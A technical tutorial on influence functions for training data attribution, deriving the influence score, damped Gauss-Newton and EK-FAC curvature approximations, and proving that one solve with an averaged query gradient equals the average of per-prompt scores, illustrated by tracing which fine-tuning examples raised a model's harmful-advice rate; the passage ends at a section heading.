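# Attributing a behavior rate over many prompts to training data with one averaged query gradient

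## Influence scores and behavior rates

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would differ if one training example had carried slightly more or less weight. Hampel introduced them in robust statistics in 1974, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks. They are one method of training data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behavior back to its training data.

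Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model, continuing a finished model's training on a smaller, more specialized dataset of 5,900 career questions with answers. Afterwards the model gives harmful advice in 45 of 100 answers, and the developer wants to know which training examples raised that rate. These figures are close to those in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, where Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on wrong career advice.

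The direct way to measure how a training example affects the behavior rate is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training again, and measuring the change in the rate. Ranking all 5,900 examples this way would take 5,900 retraining runs. Beyond the computing time, the effect of one example would be hard to detect, because a rate of 45 percent measured on 100 independent answers has a standard error of about five percentage points, and removing one example will usually move the rate by far less than that. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on the existing model.

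### The influence score

Training searches for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Write L(zᵢ, θ) for the loss on training example zᵢ, a number that is large when the model predicts the example badly, N for the number of training examples, and θ̂ for the parameters that minimize the average. Now give one example, zₘ, a little extra weight ε:

θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(zₘ, θ)

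At ε = 0 this is the original training problem. Setting ε = −1/N removes the example from the data, and setting ε = 1/N adds a second copy of it.

The developer cares about a quantity f(θ) that depends on the parameters, such as the probability of a particular harmful answer. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity a measurement function. The influence score of example m is the derivative of f(θ̂(ε)) with respect to ε at ε = 0.

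The formula follows in two steps. At a minimum the gradient of the objective is zero, so for every small ε

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(zₘ, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(zₘ, θ̂) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Solving for dθ̂/dε yields the shift in the parameters, −H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ̂). The chain rule then turns the shift in the parameters into a change in f:

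score(m) = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ̂)

In words, the score is minus the query gradient, times the inverse Hessian, times the gradient of the training loss on example m.

The query gradient ∇f points in the direction in which a small step of the parameters raises the measured quantity fastest. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) uses the same name. The training gradient ∇L(zₘ, θ̂) points in the direction that raises the loss on example m. Training moves the parameters to lower the loss, so extra weight on the example pushes them opposite to this gradient, which is where the minus sign comes from.

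The inverse Hessian sits between the two gradients. Koh and Liang describe its role as the "resistance" of the other training points. One example can shift the parameters only a little in a direction where the average loss rises steeply, because the rest of the data holds them in place, but the same push moves them much further in a direction where the loss is nearly flat.

Suppose a model has one parameter, a training example's gradient is −3, the second derivative of the average loss is 2, and the query gradient is 0.5. The example's score is −0.5 × (1/2) × (−3) = 0.75. Removing it from a set of 5,900 should lower f by about 0.75/5,900, or 0.00013. If the second derivative were 200 instead of 2, the score would be 0.0075.

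A positive score here means that giving the training example more weight raises the measured quantity. Published formulas differ in what a positive score means. Koh and Liang measure the loss on a test item, so for them a positive score marks a training example that makes the prediction worse. Heo and colleagues write no minus sign because they score the removal of an example. *CUPID* (2025), a paper on curating training data for robots, gives the effect of leaving an example out as −1/N times the influence and the effect of adding one as +1/N times the influence.

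### From the Hessian to a damped Gauss-Newton matrix

As Koh and Liang state, the derivation assumes that the parameters minimize the training loss and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Large neural networks do not meet these conditions. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and around the final parameters the loss is flat in some directions and curves downward in others.

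The inverse Hessian divides the gradient by the curvature along each direction, so a curvature of 0.001 multiplies the gradient by 1,000. If the curvature along any direction is zero, the inverse does not exist. Along a direction with negative curvature, the gradient's sign flips and the predicted shift goes the wrong way.

The usual first remedy is damping, which adds a small positive constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.1, a flat direction gets curvature 0.1 and the inverse exists again, but a direction with curvature −0.5 only moves to −0.4. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, point out that negative curvatures occur in practice and need not be small, so damping alone does not fix the formula.

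For this reason most work on large models also swaps the Hessian for the Gauss-Newton matrix G. Its construction treats the network's raw outputs as a linear function of the parameters near θ̂, while keeping the true curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs:

G = average over the training data of JᵀSJ

J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and S holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The part that G leaves out comes from the curvature of the network itself. The cross-entropy loss used to train language models is convex in the outputs, so the remaining part never curves downward. Adding λ then makes the curvature at least λ in every direction, and the formula that people compute in practice is

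score(m) = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ̂)

where I is the identity matrix and θ̂ now stands for wherever training stopped. Authors often go on calling the middle factor the inverse Hessian.

This matrix is too large to write out, since it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. The developer only needs the product of the inverse with a vector, called an inverse-Hessian-vector product, or "solve" for short. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, note that iterative methods may take thousands of steps for one solve, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. The order of multiplication determines how many solves are needed. Applying the solve to every training gradient would take 5,900 solves in the developer's case. The standard approach is to apply it once to the query gradient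 and then take a dot product with each training gradient, which requires little computation. The number of solves then depends on how many quantities the developer measures.

### What the score predicts

When the assumptions hold, the score predicts the results of leave-one-out retraining well. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model, a simple classifier with a convex loss, on images of handwritten digits. For each of the 500 training examples with the largest scores for a chosen test image, they retrained the model without that example. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes.

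For neural networks, influence estimates often match the results of retraining poorly. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap into five parts. First, retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the formula describes a shift from the trained ones. Second, damping holds the parameters close to where they were. Third, training had not converged. Fourth, the formula is a linear approximation. Fifth, the formula's linear system is solved only approximately. The first three accounted for most of the gap in all the networks they examined. For most networks, the errors from the last two were at least ten times smaller.

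Bae and colleagues interpret influence scores as estimates of what they call the proximal Bregman response function, rather than of the effect of retraining from scratch. This function gives the result of slightly increasing or decreasing the weight on one example while penalizing changes in the model's predictions on the training data and distance from the trained parameters. It therefore describes local changes to the existing model. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to find suspicious examples, but it doesn't guarantee what a new training run would produce.

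Retraining is also an awkward benchmark because two training runs on the same data can produce different models, since the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore aims to predict how the distribution of outcomes over many runs depends on the dataset. In its framework, influence functions are a limiting case of differentiating through the steps of training, without the assumption of convexity. This justifies the formula for neural networks better than the original derivation did.

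Evidence on the accuracy of influence scores is mixed. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues retrained models on subsets of the data and compared the outcomes with the predictions of influence functions. With accurate solves, they found a rank correlation of around 0.5 in many settings, so the scores are informative about the order of the examples but leave much unexplained. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores pick out the sentences that teach a model a given property, such as a grammatical construction. They trained small GPT-2-type language models, one on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that carry the property, to confirm that the model learned the property from those sentences. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always carry the property. A developer who reads the top of such a ranking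 can therefore expect some examples that share only a side feature with the harmful answers.

The score is also less suited to large changes in the training data. It is a derivative, so it describes the effect of very small changes in an example's weight. It is reasonable to treat removing one example out of 5,900 as a small change. But if the developer deletes a fifth of the dataset, adding up the individual scores ignores how examples reinforce or replace one another.

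### Measuring a behavior

The formula allows many choices of the measurement function f, but f must be a single number computed from the model's parameters, with any prompts and answers held fixed. Klochkov and Liu use the average log-probability that a language model assigns to the words of a given answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the sum of the losses over a whole test set as an example.

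The function f must also be differentiable, because it enters the formula only through its gradient. Suppose the developer sets f to 1 if the model's most likely answer to a prompt is harmful, and to 0 otherwise. A tiny change in the parameters almost never changes that answer, so the gradient of f is zero almost everywhere. All 5,900 influence scores are then zero, even for examples that greatly increased the harmful behavior. At the rare points where the answer does change, f jumps and has no gradient.

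The 45 percent has the same defect. A behavior rate is the probability that the model shows a given behavior, averaged over a set of prompts. The developer measures it by sampling answers and having somebody judge them. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, drew ten answers to each of 44 prompts, had a second language model score each answer from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and counted scores below 3 as misaligned. Such a count is always a whole number. If the developer changes the parameters slightly and samples again with the same random numbers, the same 100 answers come out and the count stays at 45, until some answer changes enough to be judged differently and the count moves by one. The judge's scores don't provide a derivative either, because the judge reads finished text, which has no derivative with respect to the parameters that produced it.

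Behind the count, though, lies a smooth quantity. Let x₁ to x_K be the prompts, let p(a | xₖ, θ) be the probability that the model with parameters θ gives answer a to prompt xₖ, and let v(xₖ, a) be 1 if the judge finds that answer harmful and 0 if not. The behavior rate is

R(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₐ p(a | xₖ, θ) · v(xₖ, a)

R has a gradient because each probability in the sum changes smoothly with θ and the verdicts do not depend on θ. The gradient is hard to compute because the inner sum runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads and writes), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and the developer has seen 100 of them.

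So the developer must either estimate the gradient of R from sampled answers, as Paulo and colleagues do using the judge's scores as weights, or replace R with something easier to differentiate. The second approach is the common one for choosing training data. In *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) observe that existing methods often use the loss on reference answers as a proxy for performance. They note that lowering this loss is not the same as improving performance, such as the share of generated programs that pass their tests.

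The influence score is linear in the query gradient, so a developer can compute the influence on an average over many prompts with a single solve, using the averaged gradient, instead of a separate solve for each prompt. The developer must also choose what to average: the log-probability of a chosen answer, its probability, its logit (the log-odds, log(p/(1−p))), or the judged outcome of sampled answers. Each has a different gradient, so each can rank different training examples highest. Kowal and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared measurement functions. The loss on test examples brought up training data tied to generic concepts in the prompts, while a measure built on the trait itself recovered the relevant data more directly.

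## Why one solve with the mean gradient is enough

Suppose the developer has n prompts and a separate measurement function fₖ for each one, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer to prompt k. Scoring each training example on every prompt and averaging its n scores gives the same result as one solve with the averaged gradient.

### The proof

Write qₖ for the query gradient of fₖ, gₘ for the gradient of the training loss on example m, and B for (G + λI)⁻¹, the inverse of the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. The influence score of example m for prompt k is

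scoreₖ(m) = −qₖᵀ B gₘ

Let F(θ) = (1/n) Σₖ fₖ(θ) be the average of the measurement functions. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the gradient of F is the mean query gradient, q̄ = (1/n) Σₖ qₖ. Multiplying a sum of vectors by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each vector and then summing, so

B q̄ = (1/n) Σₖ B qₖ

The dot product with −gₘ is linear as well, and therefore

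−(B q̄)ᵀ gₘ = (1/n) Σₖ scoreₖ(m)

The left side takes one solve and the right side takes n.

F is a single number that depends smoothly on the parameters, so it is a measurement function. The left side is therefore the influence score of example m on F, by the ordinary definition. Grosse and colleagues list the mean validation loss among the quantities people typically measure, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) also allows the mean loss on a held-out set.

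The equality does not depend on training having converged, on B being close to the true inverse Hessian, or on the prompts resembling one another. It holds even if the individual scores are wrong, in which case the error in the score on F is the average of their errors.

### Why the solve is on the query side

The developer can compute qᵀBg by multiplying B with either vector first, because B is symmetric and qᵀB is therefore the transpose of Bq. A Hessian is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not affect second derivatives, and the Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀSJ is symmetric because S is. Adding λI and inverting both preserve symmetry.

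The query side takes less computation than the training side, since there are 44 prompts against 5,900 training examples, and one solve is enough with the mean query gradient. Even after averaging the queries, the developer still needs the gradient of every training example for the dot products.

Symmetry also allows the reverse shortcut. One solve with the sum of a group's training gradients gives the group's estimated effect on many measurement functions. *Clustered Influence Functions* (Badó and Fenech, 2026) applies this to many groups. It clusters the training gradients, solves once per cluster, stores the solved vectors, and combines them according to how many members of each cluster a group contains. For 150 groups of images, this cut the computing time on one network from 75 hours to 5.4. The method is approximate because it replaces all the gradients in a cluster with their average,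 but the step that combines the solved vectors is exact.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters and the Hessian diag(4, 1), so the training loss curves four times as strongly along the first parameter as along the second. Solving with the Hessian divides the first entry of a vector by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. There are three prompts and two training examples, a and b. The loss gradients of a and b are (−2, 0) and (0, −1.5).

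| Prompt | Query gradient | After the solve | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (12, 0) | (3, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| Average | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 |

The developer can compute the last row by averaging the three scores in each column. Solving once with the mean gradient (4, 1) to get (1, 1), then taking the dot products with (2, 0) and (0, 1.5), the negatives of the two training gradients, gives the same row. Example a ranks first, although it affects only one of the three prompts.

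Prompt 1 has this much effect because its query gradient has length 12, while the other two have lengths 1 and 2. Some developers scale each query gradient to length 1 so that no prompt dominates. The three gradients then become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), their mean is (0.333, 0.667), and the solve gives (0.083, 0.667). Example a now scores 0.167 and b scores 1.0, so their order has reversed.

The scaled version still takes one solve and still gives an exact average of three scores, but dividing a query gradient by its length divides that prompt's score by the same number. Example a's score on prompt 1 drops from 6 to 0.5, and b's score on prompt 3 drops from 3 to 1.5. The result is the influence on (f₁/12 + f₂ + f₃/2)/3, with the divisors held constant. If the developer wants to know what changes the plain average of f₁, f₂ and f₃, the unscaled ranking is the right one. A long query gradient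 means that a small change in the parameters moves that prompt's quantity a lot, so the prompt contributes more to changes in the average. Scaling makes sense for finding training examples that push in the right direction on many prompts, whatever the size of the push.

The solved vector (1, 1) is a direction in parameter space, which Choi and colleagues call the "target direction" of the measurement function. Among all small steps δ with the same damped curvature term ½ δᵀ(G + λI)δ, a positive multiple of Bq̄ increases F the most. The mean query gradient (4, 1) points mostly along the first parameter, but steps in that direction raise the training loss faster, so the solve reduces the first component from 4 to 1. In the example, the step 0.01 · (1, 1) raises F by about 0.05. The score of a training example measures how far extra weight on that example pushes the model along the target direction.

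### Weighted averages and contrasts

The proof works for any fixed weights wₖ in place of 1/n. The measurement function is then Σₖ wₖfₖ, its gradient is Σₖ wₖqₖ, and one solve with that vector gives the weighted sum of the scores. The weights may be negative, so one query can compare two groups of prompts. Suppose the developer has 44 general prompts and 50 career prompts, and wants the training examples that raised harmful advice on the general prompts more than on the career prompts. The query gives each general prompt a weight of 1/44 and each career prompt a weight of −1/50, and a training example that raises both averages equally scores zero.

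In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such a contrast to find the sentences that teach small language models grammar. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they took between 307 and 462 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they computed the margin m, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and the loss −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). They averaged the loss within each type of pair, then over the types, so that every type counts equally.

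The gradient of this loss is −σ(−m)∇m, so a pair with a margin of 3, which the model already gets right, has a weight of 0.05 in the mean query gradient, and a pair with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5. These weights depend on the trained model, but the proof still holds because the loss on each pair is itself a measurement function, and the weights come from applying the chain rule to it.

Dai and colleagues then needed only one query gradient per phenomenon to rank about 2.4 million training sentences. To test the rankings, they removed 60,000 top-ranked sentences that did not themselves contain the phenomenon, and retrained. For all 15 phenomena in all five models, accuracy on held-out pairs fell further than after removing 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar word frequency. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. The result supports ranking with an averaged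 query, but the experiment did not include rankings from single pairs as a control, so we can't tell how much the averaging contributed.

### Operations that keep the equality

The proof requires B to be the same matrix for every prompt, but B need not be accurate. The developer can replace the inverse Hessian with any fixed approximation, such as the EK-FAC approximation that Grosse and colleagues fit once per model, or even the identity matrix. The scores change, but their average still equals the score of the mean query gradient.

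Koh and Liang describe an iterative solver that draws random training examples at each step and uses their curvature to improve its estimate of the solved vector. If every prompt uses the same draws, the solver is a fixed linear map, so solving once with the mean gradient gives exactly the mean of the per-prompt solutions. If each solve uses fresh draws, the two are equal only on average over the draws.

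Conjugate gradients, the other solver they describe, chooses its step lengths based on its input vector, so its output is not linear in that input if the developer stops it early. In the two-parameter example, one step from zero multiplies a query gradient v by vᵀv / vᵀHv. This gives the exact answer for each of the three separate query gradients, because each lies along an axis. For the mean (4, 1), the factor is 17/65, which gives (1.05, 0.26) instead of (1, 1) and cuts b's score from 1.5 to 0.39. A second step gives the exact answer. The developer should therefore check convergence on the mean query gradient itself.

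The equality also holds if we divide each score by a number that depends only on the training example, because that number factors out of the sum over prompts. Dai and colleagues divide by √(gₘᵀBgₘ), the length of the training gradient as measured by B. This division goes back to *RelatIF* (2020), which found that plain influence functions tended to pick out atypical or misclassified training examples that had little to do with the test item. After the division, the top examples were more specific to the test item.

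A random projection that compresses all gradients with the same matrix is harmless for the equality too, because it is another fixed linear map.

### Operations that break it

Cosine similarity divides each score by the lengths of the training gradient and the query gradient, and the query gradient's length varies from prompt to prompt. Measured with B, the three query gradients in the example have lengths 6, 1 and 2, and the two training gradients have lengths 1 and 1.5. The cosine similarities are 1, 0 and 0 for a, and 0, 1 and 1 for b. Their averages rank b above a, at 0.67 against 0.33, but the cosine similarity with the mean query gradient ranks a above b, at 0.89 against 0.45.

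Weighting each qₖ by the inverse of its length measured with B takes a solve for every prompt, because that length is √(qₖᵀBqₖ), which requires Bqₖ. If the developer already had the weights, one solve would be enough. The developer can compute the plain lengths 12, 1 and 2 without a solve.

The two kinds of length give different results because the order of scaling to length 1 and multiplying by a matrix matters. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source data attribution library that offers both operations, and the developers explain how to combine them on the library's *Gradient Preprocessing* documentation page. For plain dot products, it is enough to apply H⁻¹ to the query gradient. For cosine similarity, the user must apply H⁻¹ᐟ², the square root of the inverse, to both the query and training gradients, then scale them to length 1. Scaling a raw training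 gradient first divides it by the wrong length.

In the example, H⁻¹ᐟ² is diag(½, 1), so multiplying by it shortens a from length 2 to 1 and leaves b at 1.5. The average scores are 2 for a and 1.5 for b. Dividing them by the original lengths gives 1 for both, while dividing them by the new lengths gives 2 for a and 1 for b.

When a user of the library averages the queries, it also matters whether they scale the gradients before or after averaging. Scaling the mean query gradient to length 1 multiplies every training example's score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. Scaling each query gradient before averaging can reverse the ranking, as it did above.

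Adam-style normalization can also be applied after averaging. As the library's developers define it, it divides each entry of a gradient by a number computed once from the whole dataset. This is multiplication by a fixed diagonal matrix, so the mean of the normalized gradients equals the normalized mean. The developers call the operation nonlinear and advise against applying it to an averaged gradient, but averaging first is a problem only if a random projection has already mixed the entries, because the user can then no longer scale them one by one.

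The equality also fails when the developer applies a threshold or top-k list to each prompt separately. A threshold of 2 on each score in the table leaves a's 6 but removes all of b's scores except the 3, so b's average falls from 1.5 to 1. If the developer instead counts how often each example ranks first, b does so on two of the three prompts. TRAK, an attribution method built on random projections, sets small scores to zero, which causes the same problem if it happens before the averaging.

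Taking a maximum over groups of prompts, as the data-selection method LESS does over subtasks, needs one solve per group, using that group's mean query gradient. If prompt 1 forms one group and prompts 2 and 3 another, the group averages are 6 and 0 for a, and 0 and 2.25 for b. No single fixed average of the query gradients gives both maxima, 6 and 2.25.

Compression can also break the equality if the developer compresses each query separately. Grosse and colleagues store a rank-32 approximation of each solved query gradient so that they can keep many in memory. The gradient for one layer's weights is a matrix, and the approximation keeps only its 32 strongest components. Which components are strongest depends on the query, so the average of the compressed matrices differs from the compressed average. If the example's two parameters are placed on the diagonal of a 2×2 matrix, the solved vectors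 (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2) become rank-1 matrices, which a rank-1 approximation preserves exactly. Their average, diag(1, 1), has rank 2, so a rank-1 approximation drops half of it.

Grosse and colleagues found that rank-32 compression caused negligible error for individual queries on their largest model. An average over many prompts may need a higher rank for the same accuracy, because it mixes components from all of them. But averaging leaves only one solved vector to store, so the developer may not need to compress it.

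### Adding up over training examples is a different matter

The formula is also linear in the training gradients, so the estimated effect of removing a group of training examples is the sum of their individual estimates. The actual effect of removing the group, however, need not equal the sum of the effects of removing each example alone. By contrast, the change in F is always exactly the average of the changes in the fₖ, because F is defined as their average. This holds however much the model changes and whether or not influence functions describe the change well.

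Suppose a model has one parameter θ and predicts θ for every input. Its loss on a training example with value z is ½(θ − z)², so training sets θ to the mean of the data. With ten training examples, five with value 1 and five with value 0, θ = 0.5 and the second derivative of the loss is 1. For the measurement function f = θ, each example with value 1 has a score of 0.5, and influence functions predict that removing it lowers f by 0.05. The true drop is 0.056, from 5/10 to 4/9. If all five are removed, the predicted drop is 0.25, but the true drop is 0.5. Adding up the exact effects of the five single removals gives only 0.28, so most of the error comes from adding up single-removal effects rather than from the influence scores.

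Linearity over prompts still holds in the same example. If the measurement functions are θ for one prompt and 3θ for another, their average is 2θ. Removing the five examples lowers the two quantities by 0.5 and 1.5, and their average by exactly 1.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured how accurate the sums are in practice. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, removed groups of similar or influential examples making up 0.25 to 25 percent of the data, and retrained each time. The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the errors in size were often large, and in most settings the prediction was too small. They also show that a high correlation is not guaranteed in general. The formula itself is not additive when f is the loss on the removed examples, because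 f then changes with the group.

In *Bergson*, Quirke and colleagues name additivity over training examples as an assumption of the methods in their library, and they give some evidence on it for language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2, retrained it 400 times, and computed the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between summed influence scores and the outcomes of retraining. Influence functions with EK-FAC scored 0.26, while MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, scored 0.98. Both methods add up scores over training examples, so additivity can't explain EK-FAC's low score in this setting. The developer's case is different because a ranking would pick out many similar examples for deletion.

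Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that adding two near-duplicate training examples has about the same effect as adding one, though a sum of influence scores counts both in full. They trace the additivity to the first-order approximation and add a second-order term that depends on pairs of examples and on the curvature of the measurement function. When they used it to select instruction-tuning data for a language model with 8 billion parameters, it beat the earlier methods on five of seven tasks, in a setting where ordinary influence scores did worse than random selection. The curvature of an average is the average of the curvatures, so the corrected formula is still linear over prompts. But the pairwise term needs the parameter shift Bgₘ for every candidate training example, so the developer is back to solving on the training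 side.

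## Averaged queries in EK-FAC influence functions

The developer still has to choose the matrix B. A common choice for language models is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters. Fitting it takes a lot of compute, but each solve afterwards takes only a few matrix multiplications.

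### Fitting the curvature of one layer

A linear layer with M inputs and P outputs multiplies each token's input vector a by a P×M weight matrix W to give the output s = Wa. If d is the gradient of the measured quantity with respect to s, then the token's contribution to the gradient with respect to W is the matrix daᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢaⱼ. The layer uses the same weights for every token, so the gradient for a whole text is the sum of these matrices over its tokens.

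If M and P are both 4,096, the layer has 16.8 million weights, and its part of the Gauss-Newton matrix G has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. The first simplification ignores curvature between layers, so each layer has its own block of G and its own solve. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers and kept only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters.

For a single token, the layer's block is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ddᵀ over the data. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix and arranges the results in one large matrix. The second simplification replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

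average(aaᵀ ⊗ ddᵀ) ≈ A ⊗ D, where A = average(aaᵀ) and D = average(ddᵀ)

A is the covariance of the layer's inputs and D is the covariance of its output gradients, both computed without subtracting the mean. Each has 16.8 million entries in the example, which is easy to store. The replacement is exact if the inputs and output gradients are independent.

To compute the output gradients in D, Grosse and colleagues sample a token at each position from the model's own predictions and backpropagate its log-probability. They do this because, for a language model trained with cross-entropy, G equals the Fisher information matrix, which is an average over tokens sampled this way. Using the real next tokens of the training texts would give a different matrix with less favorable properties.

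Up to this point the method is K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 for optimization. The eigenvalue correction starts from two eigendecompositions, A = VΛ_AVᵀ and D = UΛ_DUᵀ. The columns of V are input patterns that are uncorrelated with one another, and the columns of U are uncorrelated patterns in the output gradients. Each pair of an output pattern i and an input pattern j is an eigenvector of A ⊗ D, and its eigenvalue is the product of the two separate eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps these eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each of them directly:

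Λᵢⱼ = average of (UᵀPV)ᵢⱼ²

where P here is the gradient matrix for a text with sampled tokens.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Half of the tokens have input (2, 0) and output gradient (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the other half have input (0, 1) and output gradient (0, 2) or (0, −2). Then A = diag(2, 0.5) and D = diag(0.5, 2), and the eigenvectors of both are the coordinate axes.

| Weight | Product of eigenvalues (K-FAC) | Measured curvature (EK-FAC) |
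|---|---|---|
| output 1, input 1 | 1 | 2 |
| output 1, input 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| output 2, input 1 | 4 | 0 |
| output 2, input 2 | 1 | 2 |

K-FAC puts the highest curvature on the weight from input 1 to output 2, but the true curvature there is zero, because the second output never has a gradient when the first input is active. The measured values are exact in this example. In a real layer they are right only along the eigenvectors of A ⊗ D, which may not be the eigenvectors of the true curvature matrix.

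Correlations between tokens are another problem in real texts. The average squared gradient of a 512-token text would be 512 times that of one token if the tokens contributed independent gradients, and 512² = 262,144 times if they contributed identical ones. Grosse and colleagues expect the correlation to differ by direction, with directions for topics more correlated than directions for grammatical roles. They fit A and D as if tokens were independent, then measure Λ on the exact summed gradients, which corrects the scale in each direction.

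Damping adds λ to every entry of Λ. Grosse and colleagues set λ separately for each layer, to 0.1 times the mean of its Λ, which is 0.1 in the example. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues instead use a fixed λ of 0.001, fit the covariances on 5,000 training examples by default, and keep the attention layers rather than the perceptron layers.

Grosse and colleagues checked the approximation by comparing EK-FAC scores with the proximal Bregman response function, the local change to the trained model that influence functions approximate. On small datasets and on a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC scores correlated with this function about as well as the iterative solver's scores did, and better than plain dot products between gradients. The comparison tests only the approximation to G, not whether the scores match the effects of retraining.

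### One solve for n prompts

The mean query gradient enters after the fit. The developer runs a backward pass for each prompt and adds the result to a running total, which is one matrix per layer with the same shape as the weights. The memory needed does not grow with the number of prompts. Dividing the total by n gives the mean Q̄, and the solve then takes three steps:

R = UᵀQ̄V

Tᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / (Λᵢⱼ + λ)

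X = UTVᵀ

The first step rotates Q̄ into the eigenvector coordinates, the second divides each entry by its damped curvature, and the third rotates the result back. The rotations and divisors are the same for every prompt, so the proof applies and X is exactly the mean of the n separate solutions.

In the two-by-two example, the rotations change nothing and only the division remains. Here are two prompts with made-up query gradients:

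| Weight | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean | Damped curvature | Solved mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| output 1, input 1 | 8.4 | 0 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| output 1, input 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| output 2, input 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| output 2, input 2 | 0 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1 |

The second row shows the effect of the eigenvalue correction on a query. The query's entry grows from 0.1 to 1 because only damping resists a change in that weight. With the uncorrected K-FAC value of 0.25 and the same damping, it would have grown to only 0.29.

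The developer then streams over the training data. For each example, the developer computes the loss gradient, multiplies it entry by entry with X, and sums the products over all layers. The score is the negative of that sum. If an example's gradient is −1 on both weights into output 1 and 0 elsewhere, its score is 2 + 1 = 3, the average of the 4 and 2 it would get from the two prompts separately. The developer can then discard the gradient, because it isn't used for any other query.

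The sum also splits by token, with token t contributing −dₜᵀXaₜ in one layer. The developer can therefore see which passage of a training example raises the average. Grosse and colleagues warn against reading a token's contribution as the effect of deleting it, because the activations at each token carry information from earlier tokens and the gradients carry information from later ones.

The documentation page *Gradient Collection* for the Bergson software describes an option to merge all query items into one, by mean or by sum, instead of scoring each individually. The sum gives the same ranking as the mean but multiplies every score by the number of query items. Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* lists EK-FAC among the Hessian approximations that users can choose. Kowal and colleagues accumulate their query gradients incrementally to save memory.

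### Many separate queries in memory

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues wanted influence scores for dozens of queries, with a separate list of influential texts for each. The solves took little compute, but computing training gradients for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and repeating that for each query was infeasible.

To reduce computation, "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" first filters the training data, keeping for each query the 10,000 sequences with the highest TF-IDF score, a measure of word overlap that gives more weight to rare words. This filter misses sequences that influence the model through an abstract similarity but share few words with the query. An averaged query would also need a separate filter for each prompt, because a mean gradient has no text to match.

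Their second remedy, query batching, computes each training gradient once and takes its inner product with every query. All the solved query gradients must then be in memory at once, so they compress the gradient matrices to rank 32. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, each compressed matrix has 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a factor of 64. This let them hold hundreds of queries in memory, and their experiments scanned at least 10 million sequences. For a query about shutting down an AI assistant, the scores from the compressed and uncompressed gradients were highly correlated.

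Batching gives the developer a score for every pair of prompt and training example, and she can average the scores afterwards. A mean query gradient gives her only the averages, but it avoids compression error and needs only one inner product per training example. In the square layer above, the mean uses less memory only when there are more than 64 prompts. The 44 compressed queries of the developer's evaluation would take up about two thirds of the space of one uncompressed mean, but for thousands of prompts, only the mean fits in memory.

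### Does a mean query compress?

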